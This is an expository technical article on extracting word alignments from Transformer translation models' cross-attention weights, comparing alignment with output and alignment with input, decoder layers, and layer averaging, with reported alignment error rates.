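# Reading word alignments from Transformer attention weights: the choice of decoding step and layer

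## Word alignment, alignment error and attention in a translation Transformer

Word alignment is the task of marking which words in a sentence correspond to which words in its translation. In the German *ein Schüler* and the English *a student*, *ein* corresponds to *a* and *Schüler* to *student*, and these links make up the pair's word alignment. Researchers worked on the problem for decades because older translation systems needed alignments. Neural systems translate without them, but the Transformer, the standard neural architecture, computes something similar. For each target word, it gives every source word a number called an attention weight. Between 2019 and 2023, several groups tested how good an alignment can be read from these weights and where in the network to read it, mostly on small models with six layers.

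The formal definition comes from Och and Ney (2003), in *A Systematic Comparison of Various Statistical Alignment Models*. For a source sentence of $J$ words and a target sentence of $I$ words, an alignment is a set of position pairs:

$$A \subseteq \{(j,i) : j = 1,\dots,J;\; i = 1,\dots,I\}$$

A word alignment can be any set of links between source and target words, so a word may have several links or none. The German *übermorgen* needs four, because its English equivalent is *the day after tomorrow*.

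Och and Ney list the older uses of word alignment: extracting bilingual dictionaries from translated text, building statistical translation systems, and transferring grammatical analysis from a language with good tools to one without them. By 2020 the most important use was transferring markup, according to *End-to-End Neural Word Alignment Outperforms GIZA++* (Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero, 2020). If an author underlines part of a sentence or puts it in HTML tags, the matching part of the translation needs the same markup. Training data for translation rarely contains such markup, so a program translates the bare text and then copies the markup to the aligned words.

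Alignments also let a company enforce its own terminology. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested dictionary-guided decoding in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*. The system checks each new target word and, if it aligns with a source term that has a prescribed translation, replaces it with that translation. Alignments can help with error analysis too. *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models* (Garg, Peitz and colleagues, 2019) mentions under-translation, where a system leaves out part of the source, and a source phrase with no links can be a sign of this error.

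### Alignment error rate

People do not fully agree on which words correspond. Och and Ney single out idioms, free translations and function words that have no counterpart in the other language. Annotators therefore mark two sets of links: sure links $S$, which any good alignment should contain, and possible links $P$, which are acceptable but not required. Every sure link also counts as possible, so $S$ lies within $P$. Alignment error rate (AER), which Och and Ney introduced in 2000, compares a proposed alignment $A$ with both sets:

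$$\mathrm{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

Suppose an aligner proposes 4 links for a sentence with 3 sure links. Three of the proposed links are in $P$, and two of those are also in $S$. The fraction is (2 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 5/7, so the AER is 2/7, or 28.6%. The error comes from one missed sure link and one proposed link outside $P$.

An alignment gets a perfect score of 0 when it contains every link in $S$ and none outside $P$. Leaving out a merely possible link is not an error, but including one slightly lowers the error rate if the alignment has other mistakes. For example, adding a fifth link that is in $P$ but not in $S$ would lower the error rate from 28.6% to 25%.

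The test sets are small because marking links by hand is slow. Garg and colleagues use 508 sentence pairs for German–English, 447 for English–French and 248 for Romanian–English, and most later studies use the same sets. The German–English set contains 10,534 links, of which 91% are sure.

### Statistical aligners and symmetrisation

Statistical aligners, which are older than neural translation, are the standard that attention-based alignment has to beat. A statistical aligner learns which words translate which from how they co-occur in a large collection of sentence pairs with no links marked. For example, the sample input on the page of the tool *fast_align* has three German sentences with their English translations. *Neue* occurs in two of the German sentences, and *new* occurs in the translations of the same two. Across millions of sentence pairs, such matches become strong evidence that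 two words translate each other.

Och and Ney describe how the aligner turns this evidence into links. It treats the alignment as a hidden variable $a$ and writes the probability of one sentence given the other as a sum over all the alignments that could connect them:

$$\Pr(f \mid e) = \sum_{a} \Pr(f, a \mid e)$$

Training usually alternates between estimating how likely each link is under the current word-translation probabilities and re-estimating those probabilities from the links. After training, the program outputs the most probable alignment of each sentence pair.

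GIZA++, the most widely used of these tools, trains a sequence of models, each starting from the parameters of the one before. The sequence combines the IBM models, published in 1993, with a hidden Markov model. IBM Model 1 ignores word order. The hidden Markov model makes the position of each link depend on the position of the previous one, since neighbouring words tend to have neighbouring translations. Model 3 adds fertility, the number of words a word usually produces (four for *übermorgen*), and Model 4 combines fertility with relative position. Garg and colleagues ran five iterations of each of these four models.

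fast_align is a shortcut. Dyer, Chahuneau and Smith (2013), in *A Simple, Fast, and Effective Reparameterization of IBM Model 2*, kept the word-translation probabilities and replaced most of the machinery for positions with one preference: links should lie near the diagonal, so that a word a third of the way through one sentence links to a word about a third of the way through the other. The probability of linking target position $i$ to source position $j$ is proportional to $\exp(-\lambda\,|i/I - j/J|)$, where a larger $\lambda$ means a stronger preference. On 117 million tokens of French–English text this trained in 1.7 hours of processor time, against 17.2 for Model 4. The price on that pair was accuracy, with an AER of 16.6% against 10.4%. On Chinese–English fast_align came out slightly ahead, 44.1% to 45.8%.

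To keep the computation manageable, the models in both tools let each word on one side link to at most one word on the other. If this limit applies to the English words, all four words of *the day after tomorrow* can link to *übermorgen*, but if it applies to the German words, *übermorgen* can link to only one of the four, and the other three are left unaligned.

The usual remedy is symmetrisation, which means aligning in both directions and merging the results. The common method, grow-diagonal, starts with the links found in both directions. It then adds links found in only one direction if they are next to an accepted link and at least one of the two words has no link yet. Starting from *übermorgen*–*tomorrow*, it would link *übermorgen* to *after*, then *day*, then *the*.

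Chen and colleagues report what merging gained on the three standard test sets:

| Aligner | Language pair | AER, into English | AER, out of English | AER, symmetrised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast_align | German–English | 28.5% | 30.4% | 25.7% |
| GIZA++ | German–English | 18.8% | 19.6% | 17.8% |
| fast_align | French–English | 16.3% | 17.1% | 12.1% |
| GIZA++ | French–English | 7.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
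| fast_align | Romanian–English | 33.6% | 36.8% | 31.8% |
| GIZA++ | Romanian–English | 27.4% | 28.7% | 26.0% |

Merging the two directions beat using the better single direction in all six rows, by 1.0 to 4.2 points. Comparing a symmetrised alignment with a one-directional one therefore gives the symmetrised one an advantage, and some papers make this comparison.

### Attention as alignment in recurrent models

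When attention was introduced to machine translation, it was called alignment. The first neural translation systems used recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and update a state vector as they go. An encoder network encoded the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and a decoder network produced the translation from it. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this vector was a bottleneck and kept one vector $h_j$ per source word instead. Before producing target word $i$, their decoder scores every $h_j$ against its own current state. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that add up to 1, and the decoder uses the weighted sum of the $h_j$ to produce the word.

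Bahdanau and colleagues called the scoring network an "alignment model" and treated $\alpha_{ij}$ as the probability that target word $i$ is a translation of source word $j$. The tutorial *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) counts 3 uses of "attention" in their paper and more than 20 of "alignment".

Their evidence that the weights behave like an alignment was four English–French heat maps, which look right but are too few to measure how accurate the alignments are. For *European Economic Area*, which French puts in the opposite order as *zone économique européenne*, the largest weight jumps ahead to *Area* and then moves back one word at a time.

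Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, trained two recurrent German–English models, linked each target word to the source word with the largest attention weight, and scored the links against the 508 hand-aligned sentence pairs. The better model had an AER of 37% and the other 60%, against 31% for GIZA++. Chen and colleagues later called this comparable to GIZA++, which is generous for a gap of six points, although the GIZA++ alignment was symmetrised and the attention alignments were not. GIZA++ has an AER of 31% here but 17.8% in the table above, on the same test sentences. The two studies used different training data and segmented the text differently, so comparing AERs from different set-ups means little.

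Ghader and Monz also found that, on average, 54% of the attention weight fell on the source words that human annotators had linked to the target word. The share was 68% for nouns and 49% for verbs, and much of the remaining weight for verbs went to adverbs, auxiliaries, subjects and objects. Yet the model predicted verbs more accurately than nouns, which suggests that not every departure from the human alignment is a mistake. A German verb often cannot be translated correctly without its subject or auxiliary, so weight on those words may help the model translate it.

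Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared attention weights with word alignments in six translation directions, using fast_align instead of human annotators as the reference. In five directions, the source word with the largest weight matched fast_align's choice between 72.5% and 78.0% of the time. For German–English, the figure was 14.9%. In the example they print, all the links appear to be off by one position. The translations were still good, the same divergence occurred under other data conditions, and Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) described attention weights as "often erratic" and warned against reading them as alignments.

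### Cross-attention in the Transformer

A recurrent model of this kind has one table of attention weights per sentence, while the Transformer has dozens. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and built the encoder and the decoder from six layers each. The encoder turns the source sentence into one vector per word. At every target position, each decoder layer mixes in information from earlier target positions (self-attention) and from the source (cross-attention), then passes the result through a small feed-forward network.

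Only cross-attention connects the two languages, so the alignment has to come from there. Each layer runs several cross-attention computations in parallel, called heads; the original model had eight per layer. For head $n$ at decoder position $i$, the weights over the source are

$$a^{i}_{n} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(q^{i} W^{Q}_{n})\,(K W^{K}_{n})^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $q^i$, the query, is the decoder's vector at position $i$. The rows of $K$, the keys, are the encoder's output vectors, one per source word. The head's learned matrices $W^Q_n$ and $W^K_n$ project queries and keys into a smaller space of $d_k$ dimensions (64 in the original Transformer). The product compares the query with every key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing so large that the softmax becomes almost insensitive to small changes, which would stall training.

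The head then uses the weights to compute a weighted sum of another set of vectors, called values, which also come from the encoder output. This sum passes on through the decoder. Training optimizes the model only to predict the next target word, so the weights take whatever form helps with that, whether or not they match a word alignment.

Stacking the rows $a^i_n$ gives a table with target positions down the side and source words across the top. A model with six decoder layers and eight heads per layer produces 48 tables for each sentence pair. Researchers usually average the heads within each layer, which leaves six tables, and then link each target word to the source word with the largest weight in its row. Like a statistical aligner, this method gives each target word one link, so they usually also train a second model for the opposite direction and symmetrise the two alignments.

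A preprocessing step splits rare words into pieces, or subwords, before they reach the Transformer. In an example from Koehn and Knowles, *choreographiertes* becomes *chore*, *ograph* and *iertes*. Human annotators link whole words, so the subword weights must be merged before links can be read from them. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) average the rows that belong to the pieces of one target word, then add up the columns that belong to the pieces of one source word. Each row still adds up to 1. Koehn and Knowles had used the same rule.

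Garg and colleagues instead pick links between pieces first, then link two words if any of their pieces are linked. The order can change the result. Suppose the row for *choreographed* puts 0.2 on each of the three pieces of *choreographiertes*, 0.3 on the next word, *Gesamtkunstwerk*, and 0.1 on the end token, the special symbol that closes the source sentence. Adding first gives *choreographiertes* a total of 0.6 and the right link, whereas picking first links *choreographed* to *Gesamtkunstwerk*, which has the largest single weight.

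A translation model normally generates its own translation, with each word depending on the ones before. An aligner works with an existing translation, perhaps by a human translator, which the model might have worded differently. Forced decoding handles this by giving the decoder, at each step, the actual previous word of the existing translation instead of the model's own prediction. Since all the words are available in advance, a Transformer can compute every row of attention weights in a single pass.

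Each row of weights thus belongs to one decoding step, and each step involves two target words, one going in and one coming out. For *a student*, the example that Kobayashi and colleagues use, the steps are these:

| Decoding step (row of weights) | Word going in | Word to predict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | begin marker | *a* |
| 2 | *a* | *student* |
| 3 | *student* | end marker |

A sentence of $I$ words has $I + 1$ rows, and every word appears in two of them. *Student* is the word to predict in row 2 and the input word in row 3, so the decoder computes row 2 before it has received *student*. Early studies of the Transformer read each word's alignment from the row where it is the word to predict (row 2 for *student*), and this choice accounts for a good part of the error they reported.

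## Which decoding step to read

A target word can be aligned using the attention weights from the step that outputs it or from the next step, which takes it as input. Kobayashi and colleagues call these alignment with output and alignment with input. In the first comparison across several languages, alignment with input had an error rate 7 to 10 points lower, but the layer also differed between the two.

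### Alignment with output

Garg and colleagues set the pattern in 2019. They scored each layer separately and kept the second from the top, which gave the fewest errors. Chen and colleagues used this method as their baseline and named it Naive-Att. Write $W^{l}_{i,j}$ for the weight that row $i$ of layer $l$ gives to source word $j$, averaged over the heads. Naive-Att links target word $i$ to the source word

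$$a_{\text{out}}(i) = \operatorname*{argmax}_{j}\; W^{l}_{i,j}$$

Naive-Att is flawed because it takes row $i$ as the alignment of target word $i$, even though that word cannot affect the row. The decoder computes row $i$ from only the source sentence and target words 1 to $i-1$.

Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) pointed out a consequence of this in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*. If two translations of the same sentence agree up to word $i-1$ but their next words translate different source words, row $i$ is identical for both. Both next words therefore get the same link, and at least one of the links is wrong.

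For example, the German *Gestern las ein Schüler* can become *Yesterday a student read* or *A student read yesterday*. *Yesterday* translates *Gestern*, and *A* translates *ein*. At step 1 the decoder has received only the begin marker, so row 1 is the same for both translations. If it peaks on *Gestern*, the second translation wrongly aligns *A* with *Gestern*, and if it peaks on *ein*, the first wrongly aligns *Yesterday* with *ein*.

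Better training cannot remove this problem, because row $i$ cannot depend on a word that the decoder has not received. The problem does not always cause an error, though. Row $i$ can still peak at the right source word when the source and the earlier target words leave only one plausible next word. For example, once the decoder has received *a student*, only *liest* is left to translate in *ein Schüler liest*, so the row that predicts *reads* can peak at *liest* without having *reads* as an input. Naive-Att gets many links right for this reason.

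Chen and colleagues' second objection is that the decoder vector that produces the query at step $i$ may represent word $i-1$ better than word $i$, especially in the lower layers, because its newest input is word $i-1$. The weights in row $i$ would then show which source words are relevant to word $i-1$, but Naive-Att would align those source words with word $i$.

### Target foresight

Peter, Nix and Ney (2017), in *Generating Alignments using Target Foresight in Attention-Based Neural Machine Translation*, had identified the timing problem earlier, in a recurrent model. People often interpret attention as an alignment, Peter and colleagues observed, although it is "computed without explicit knowledge of the target word". Their remedy, target foresight, feeds that word into the attention computation. To the usual score, which compares the decoder's state $s_{i-1}$ with the source vector $h_j$,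 it adds a term for the embedding $\tilde{e}_i$ of target word $i$, the vector that represents it inside the network:

$$\tilde{\alpha}_{ij} = v_a^{\top}\tanh\!\left(W_a s_{i-1} + U_a h_j + V_a \tilde{e}_i\right)$$

The network is trained to predict word $i$, but word $i$ is now also an input. When Peter and colleagues trained the whole network this way, it learned to encode the target word in the attention weights and pass it to the decoder, and the alignment was lost. Adding noise to the attention did not help.

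Freezing most of the network did help. After ordinary training, the encoder and decoder were fixed and training continued with target foresight, so the decoder could no longer learn to read a code. On German–English, the AER fell from 38.1% to 33.9%, compared with 21.0% for GIZA++.

A larger gain came from guided alignment, a second training objective that pulls the attention weights towards an existing alignment. Guided alignment alone, using GIZA++ links, gave an AER of 29.8%. Adding target foresight, which gives the network the target word, lowered the AER by 10.8 points to 19.0%, two points better than GIZA++.

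Li (2018) points out in *Target Foresight Based Attention for Neural Machine Translation* that a model of this kind can align words but is useless for translating, because the target word is not available until the model has produced it. Garg and colleagues also note that this approach requires separate models for translation and alignment.

By 2019, the known ways around the problem were to change the network, change its training, or stop using attention weights. Ding and colleagues took the last approach, arguing that attention weights alone are insufficient for clean alignments and using gradients instead.

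### Alignment with input

Chen and colleagues found a simpler way out. An ordinary Transformer already computes a row of weights with word $i$ among its inputs, one step later. Shift-Att, their method, reads this row:

$$a_{\text{in}}(i) = \operatorname*{argmax}_{j}\; W^{l}_{i+1,\,j}$$

The method differs from Naive-Att only in the row index. It needs no retraining or new parameters, and it uses attention weights the model already computes. It doesn't use row 1, because the input there is the begin marker. It aligns the last target word using row $I+1$, where the model predicts the end marker. Naive-Att ignores that row.

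The diverging translations no longer have to share a link, because the decoder computes a different row 2 after *Yesterday* than after *A*. *Accurate Online Posterior Alignments for Principled Lexically-Constrained Decoding* (Chatterjee, Sarawagi and Jyothi, 2022) describes alignment with output as a prior alignment, estimated before observing the target word, and alignment with input as a posterior alignment, estimated afterwards.

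An invented example shows what the shift does. Suppose a shallow layer produces these weights for *ein Schüler liest* and *a student reads*, leaving out the end token for simplicity:

| Row | Word going in | Word to predict | *ein* | *Schüler* | *liest* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | begin marker | *a* | **0.40** | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 2 | *a* | *student* | **0.80** | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 3 | *student* | *reads* | 0.10 | **0.75** | 0.15 |
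| 4 | *reads* | end marker | 0.05 | 0.20 | **0.75** |

From row 2 onwards, each row peaks on the source of the word going in. The begin marker has no source word, so row 1 is nearly flat. The two methods read the table as follows:

| Target word | Alignment with output | Alignment with input |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | row 1: *ein* (correct) | row 2: *ein* (correct) |
| *student* | row 2: *ein* (wrong) | row 3: *Schüler* (correct) |
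| *reads* | row 3: *Schüler* (wrong) | row 4: *liest* (correct) |

The correct alignment has three links, all of them sure. Alignment with output produces three links, of which one is correct, so its AER is 1 − (1 + 1)/(3 + 3), or 66.7%. Even that link is correct only by luck. If row 1 had peaked on *liest*, the AER would be 100%. Alignment with input uses the same weights and gets all three links right, for an AER of 0.

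The right step depends on the layer. The result would reverse in a layer whose rows peak on the source of the word being predicted. Rows 1, 2 and 3 would then peak on *ein*, *Schüler* and *liest*, so alignment with output would be perfect, while alignment with input would link *a* to *Schüler* and *student* to *liest*.

### How much the error falls

Chen and colleagues trained a separate Transformer for each translation direction. They used 1.9 million sentence pairs for German–English, 1.1 million for French–English and 0.5 million for Romanian–English. The models have six decoder layers and 36.8 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. They added Chinese–English to test more distant languages, with 450 hand-aligned sentence pairs. After symmetrisation, the error rates were:

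| Language pair | Naive-Att (output) | Shift-Att (input) | fast_align | GIZA++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 28.1% | 17.9% | 25.7% | 17.8% |
| French–English | 16.0% | 6.6% | 12.1% | 6.1% |
| Romanian–English | 30.9% | 23.9% | 31.8% | 26.0% |
| Chinese–English | 28.9% | 20.2% | not reported | 18.5% |

Shift-Att had a lower error than Naive-Att on all four pairs, by 7.0 to 10.2 points. Naive-Att had a higher error than the statistical aligner fast_align on German and French and was only slightly better on Romanian, while Shift-Att beat fast_align by at least 5.5 points on all three. Shift-Att also beat GIZA++, another statistical aligner, on Romanian and came within two points of it on the other pairs.

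That near-tie with GIZA++ depends on symmetrisation. In a single direction, Shift-Att has an AER of 17.1% from French to English and 16.1% from English to French, against 7.1% and 7.2% for GIZA++. Merging the directions lowers the AER by about ten points for Shift-Att but only about one for GIZA++. Presumably the two translation models make different mistakes, and grow-diagonal filters many of them out. Someone with a model for only one direction can expect a worse alignment than the table shows. From Chinese to English, for instance, Shift-Att has an AER of 28.1%, against 19.6% for GIZA++.

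Chatterjee and colleagues trained new models with the same configuration and repeated the comparison in ten translation directions. They added Hindi and Japanese, which normally put the verb at the end of the sentence. Alignment with input had the lower error in every direction, by between 5.8 points (English to Romanian) and 17.1 points (English to German).

Of the two added language pairs, only Hindi–English reached a lower AER than GIZA++. After symmetrisation, its AER fell from 43.8% to 30.9%, compared with 35.9% for GIZA++. The AER for Japanese–English fell from 57.1% to 46.2%, compared with 39.7% for GIZA++. The Japanese models had the least training data, about 330,000 sentence pairs, so the weaker result could be due to the language, the amount of data, or both.

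Kobayashi and colleagues independently found the same effect in 2020. They trained a German-to-English model five times from different random starting points and scored both readings in every layer. In the best layer for each reading, AER averaged 47.7% for alignment with output and 29.8% for alignment with input. These figures come from the attention weights alone. The paper's main proposal also uses the lengths of the vectors that the weights multiply, which lowers both error rates.

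Both figures are much higher than the 33.3% and 20.9% that Chen and colleagues reported for the same direction, even though the two groups used the same model configuration. One likely reason is that Kobayashi and colleagues kept the end token as a possible choice and counted any word linked to it as unaligned. They believed that earlier studies had removed the token.

Across the five runs, the standard deviation was 1.7 points for alignment with output and 3.7 for alignment with input. With eight heads per layer instead of four, the averages were 49.3% for output and 38.7% for input, and the standard deviation for input rose to 8.9. The direction of the effect stayed the same, but its size varied too much to estimate precisely from a single training run. Chen and colleagues don't report the variation across runs for their figures.

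### Separating the step from the layer

None of these comparisons isolates the decoding step, because the layer changes too. On German–English, Naive-Att reads layer 5 and Shift-Att reads layer 3, so the fall from 28.1% to 17.9% reflects both changes. Reading the next decoding step in the same layer can make the alignment much better or much worse. The best layer for Kobayashi and colleagues was layer 4 or 5 for alignment with output and layer 2 for alignment with input. When they averaged the error rates of all six layers, the two readings were nearly equal, at 68.4% and 68.5%.

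Chatterjee and colleagues came closer to testing the timing argument by itself. They attached a small attention module to the second-highest decoder layer of an already trained translation model and trained only this module, using symmetrised Shift-Att alignments as labels. In one version, the module's query contained only the decoder's state before word $i$, while in the other it also contained the embedding of word $i$. The layer, the labels and the rest of the network were the same in both.

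Adding the word lowered the AER in all ten directions:

| Direction | Without word $i$ | With word $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 23.4% | 15.5% |
| English to German | 25.8% | 19.5% |
| French to English | 16.6% | 10.4% |
| English to French | 14.0% | 9.9% |
| Romanian to English | 29.3% | 21.8% |
| English to Romanian | 27.2% | 23.2% |
| Hindi to English | 35.1% | 28.9% |
| English to Hindi | 36.4% | 28.7% |
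| Japanese to English | 52.7% | 41.2% |
| English to Japanese | 50.9% | 42.2% |

The gains run from 4.0 to 11.5 points. This is good evidence that a missing target word makes alignment harder, as Ding and colleagues argued. The results of Peter and colleagues also support this, and their recurrent models have only one table of attention weights, so there is no layer to choose. But both experiments trained the attention to align. They show how much the target word helps a trained aligner, which may differ from how much it helps when reading alignments from an ordinary translation model.

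In the left-hand column, where neither method has the target word, the trained module had a lower error than Naive-Att in all ten directions. For German to English, the error was 23.4% against 32.4%. Part of Naive-Att's error must therefore come from something other than the missing word, probably because nothing in ordinary training pushes the weights to form an alignment.

### What forced decoding adds

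All the error rates above come from forced decoding. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that this favours alignment with input, because the decoder always receives the actual word of the translation, even when it would have predicted a different one.

A human translator might render *Gestern las ein Schüler* as *Yesterday a student read*. If the model assigns a higher probability to a translation that starts with *A*, row 1 may peak on *ein*, and alignment with output then links *Yesterday* to *ein*. Row 2 has *Yesterday* as its input regardless of what the model predicts. Such disagreements between the model and the translator should be more common in freer translations.

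Ding and colleagues had noted that forced decoding can require a model to produce words it gives low probability, which makes the alignment noisy. They therefore also tested free decoding, where the model generates its own translation. No human annotator has aligned those translations, so they ran an automatic aligner in both directions and treated the links found both times as sure and the rest as possible. This automatic reference has errors of its own, so neither test is fully satisfactory.

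When a model translates freely, its input at step $i+1$ is a word it proposed at step $i$. Alignment with output should then be more accurate than it is on existing translations, and the gap between the two readings is probably smaller than the figures above suggest. Some gap should remain, because a decoder often has several plausible next words that correspond to different source words. Chen, Kobayashi and Chatterjee and their colleagues all measured AER on existing translations, so their error rates don't show how large the remaining gap is.

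### Reading alignments during live translation

Alignment with input provides each link one step late. This is a problem when the alignment has to influence the translation as it is generated, as in dictionary-guided decoding. If the translation is already complete, the delay doesn't matter, because a program can feed in the whole sentence and read every row of attention weights at once, for example to copy HTML tags into the translation.

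With alignment with output, the system has the link by the time it chooses the word. With alignment with input, as Chatterjee and colleagues describe it, each replacement takes several stages:

1. The decoder predicts a provisional word at step $i$.
2. The system feeds this word in, runs step $i+1$, and reads the provisional word's alignment.
3. If the word aligns with a dictionary term, the system replaces it with the prescribed translation.
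4. The system runs step $i+1$ again, because its input has changed.

Translation systems usually use beam search, which keeps several partial translations at once and ranks them by probability. After a replacement, the ranking still uses the probability of the discarded word. The alignment link also belongs to the discarded word, and the prescribed word might have aligned differently.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless found a small benefit from Shift-Att over Naive-Att, though most of the gain in translation quality came from having the dictionary at all. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, and took up to three dictionary entries per sentence from the human translations of the test set. From German to English, the score was 32.3 without the dictionary, 33.7 with the dictionary and Naive-Att, and 34.3 with the dictionary and Shift-Att.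 From English to German, the scores were 24.2, 26.5 and 26.8, and the difference between Naive-Att and Shift-Att was not statistically significant.

Chatterjee and colleagues ran a similar test in five directions. They also recorded how long each system took to translate the test set:

| Direction | BLEU, output | BLEU, input | Time, output | Time, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 36.6 | 38.7 | 147 s | 443 s |
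| English to French | 38.3 | 38.7 | 93 s | 239 s |
| Romanian to English | 36.5 | 37.4 | 99 s | 241 s |
| English to Hindi | 23.6 | 21.9 | 27 s | 58 s |
| Japanese to English | 20.2 | 19.3 | 315 s | 567 s |

Alignment with input took between 1.8 and 3 times as long, because the system needs an extra decoder pass to get each link. It improved the translations from German and Romanian and, slightly, those into French. For Hindi and Japanese it made the translations worse, even though it had lowered the AER on finished sentences in those directions by 13.8 and 8.6 points. The share of prescribed translations that reached the output also fell, from 88.4% to 78.7% for Hindi and from 75.9% to 72.7% for Japanese.

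The attention module that Chatterjee and colleagues trained computes the link as soon as the decoder proposes a word, without waiting for step $i+1$. It does this by combining the word's embedding with the decoder state for the current step. Its error rates are equal to or lower than those of Shift-AET, a trained version of Shift-Att that does wait, in nine of the ten directions. With the same word-replacement procedure, the new module was only 6% to 19% faster than Shift-Att and still much slower than Naive-Att, taking 399 seconds for German to English.

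## Which layer to read, and why averaging the layers fails

In the six-layer models of 2019 and 2020, the right decoding step depends on the layer. Alignment with input works in layers 1 to 3, counting from the bottom, while alignment with output works best in layer 5. Using either step with the wrong layer makes most of the links wrong. Averaging all the layers, as was common at the time, mixes two alignments that are one word apart.

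### Error rates layer by layer

Garg and colleagues measured alignment with output in every layer of models with eight heads per layer and 60 million parameters. Chen and colleagues did the same for alignment with input on their smaller German–English models. Side by side, the error rates are:

| Layer | Output: German to English | Output: Romanian to English | Output: English to French | Input: German to English | Input: English to German |
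|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bottom) | 90.0% | 92.9% | 80.7% | 31.5% | 27.4% |
| 2 | 91.0% | 93.6% | 81.7% | 22.7% | 31.3% |
| 3 | 94.5% | 92.0% | 73.4% | 20.9% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 41.2% | 37.5% | 20.5% | 55.7% | 68.5% |
| 5 | 32.6% | 33.4% | 17.0% | 80.5% | 83.4% |
| 6 (top) | 56.3% | 48.4% | 37.9% | 81.5% | 85.1% |

Alignment with output fails in layers 1 to 3. Its error falls by more than 50 points in layer 4, is lowest in layer 5, the penultimate layer, and rises by 15 to 24 points in layer 6. Alignment with input shows nearly the opposite pattern. Its error is between 20.9% and 31.5% in layers 1 to 3, rises sharply in layer 4, and exceeds 80% in layers 5 and 6.

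The input columns suggest that the lower layers do align words, but that their weights peak on the source of the input word. Reading them as alignments of the word to predict therefore puts almost every link off by one word. A few links are still correct, because neighbouring target words sometimes share a source word, as the four words of *the day after tomorrow* share *übermorgen*. Garg and colleagues, who had only the output columns, instead took the high errors in the lower layers to mean that attention learns no meaningful alignment there, because these layers are still building a representation of the translation so far.

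The output and input columns come from different models, so the comparison is not exact. But Kobayashi and colleagues scored both readings in every layer of the same German-to-English models and found the same division, with earlier layers better for alignment with input and later layers better for alignment with output. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, describe this as a general tendency, and experiments on the decoder's internal vectors also support it.

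### Step and layer have to change together

Naive-Att reads layer 5 and has an error of 33.3% from German to English and 36.5% from English to German. Reading the same layer one decoding step later raises these errors to 80.5% and 83.4%.

Changing only the layer is no better. Chen and colleagues give no figure for alignment with output in layer 3, but Garg and colleagues do, and their layer 5 has almost the same error as Naive-Att (32.6%). Borrowing their layer 3 figure completes the grid for German to English:

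| Reading | Layer 3 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with output | 94.5% | 33.3% |
| Alignment with input | 20.9% | 80.5% |

Starting from Naive-Att in the top right corner, changing only the layer or only the decoding step makes the alignment far worse, but changing both improves it. This may help explain why nobody reported alignment with input in a Transformer before 2020. The search over layers used alignment with output and led to layer 5, where reading attention from the next step looks useless.

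The choice among the lower layers matters much less than staying below layer 4. From German to English, layers 2 and 3 differ by 1.8 points, and from English to German, layers 1 and 3 differ by 1.7. Both gaps are smaller than the standard deviation of 3.7 points that Kobayashi and colleagues measured between training runs. Kobayashi and colleagues found layer 2 best, while Chen and colleagues found layer 3 best for every language pair.

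Layer 4 is a poor compromise. Its error from German to English is 41.2% for alignment with output and 55.7% for alignment with input, so its rows probably peak sometimes on the source of the output word and sometimes on the source of the input word.

### Choosing the layer by test error

Chen and colleagues point out that Garg and colleagues picked layer 5 by comparing error rates on the test set. This normally makes a method look better than it would on new sentences, because the chosen layer can happen to suit that particular test set. The advantage is probably small here, because there were only six candidates and layer 5 had the lowest error rate on all three language pairs, by 3.5 to 8.6 points.

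The more serious drawback is practical: choosing a layer this way requires hand-aligned sentences. Garg and colleagues note that their task had a test set of alignments but no validation set. Kobayashi and colleagues also report the best layer according to human annotations. Chen and colleagues avoided using annotations by choosing the layers whose alignments agree most between the two translation directions.

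The penultimate layer became a common choice for alignment with output. For example, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, scored the fifth layer of a six-layer model.

### What averaging the layers costs

Before anyone scored the layers separately, the usual way to get one alignment from a Transformer was to average its attention weights over every layer and head. Garg and colleagues describe this as a common baseline. If $W^{l}_{i,j}$ is again the weight that row $i$ of layer $l$ gives to source word $j$, the average over $L$ layers is

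$$\bar{W}_{i,j} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} W^{l}_{i,j}$$

and each target word links to the source word with the largest average weight.

Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019), in *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, tested layer averaging on Transformers with three decoder layers, using alignment with output. After symmetrisation, the error was 50.9% for German–English, 31.4% for English–French and 39.8% for Romanian–English. On the same data, fast_align's error was 27.0%, 10.5% and 32.1%. Results like these made attention look like a poor aligner. The paper reports no results for individual layers, so it is unclear how much of the error came from averaging.

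Chen and colleagues isolated the effect by scoring each method twice on the same six-layer models, once with its best layer and once with the average of all six. The symmetrised error rates were:

| Language pair | Output, layer 5 | Output, averaged | Input, layer 3 | Input, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 28.1% | 39.8% | 17.9% | 45.5% |
| French–English | 16.0% | 21.2% | 6.6% | 55.1% |
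| Romanian–English | 30.9% | 32.7% | 23.9% | 65.3% |

Averaging the layers made every alignment worse. Error rose by 1.8 to 11.7 points for alignment with output, and by 27.6 to 48.5 points for alignment with input. On French–English, averaging increased the error of the best attention-based alignment in the table more than eightfold.

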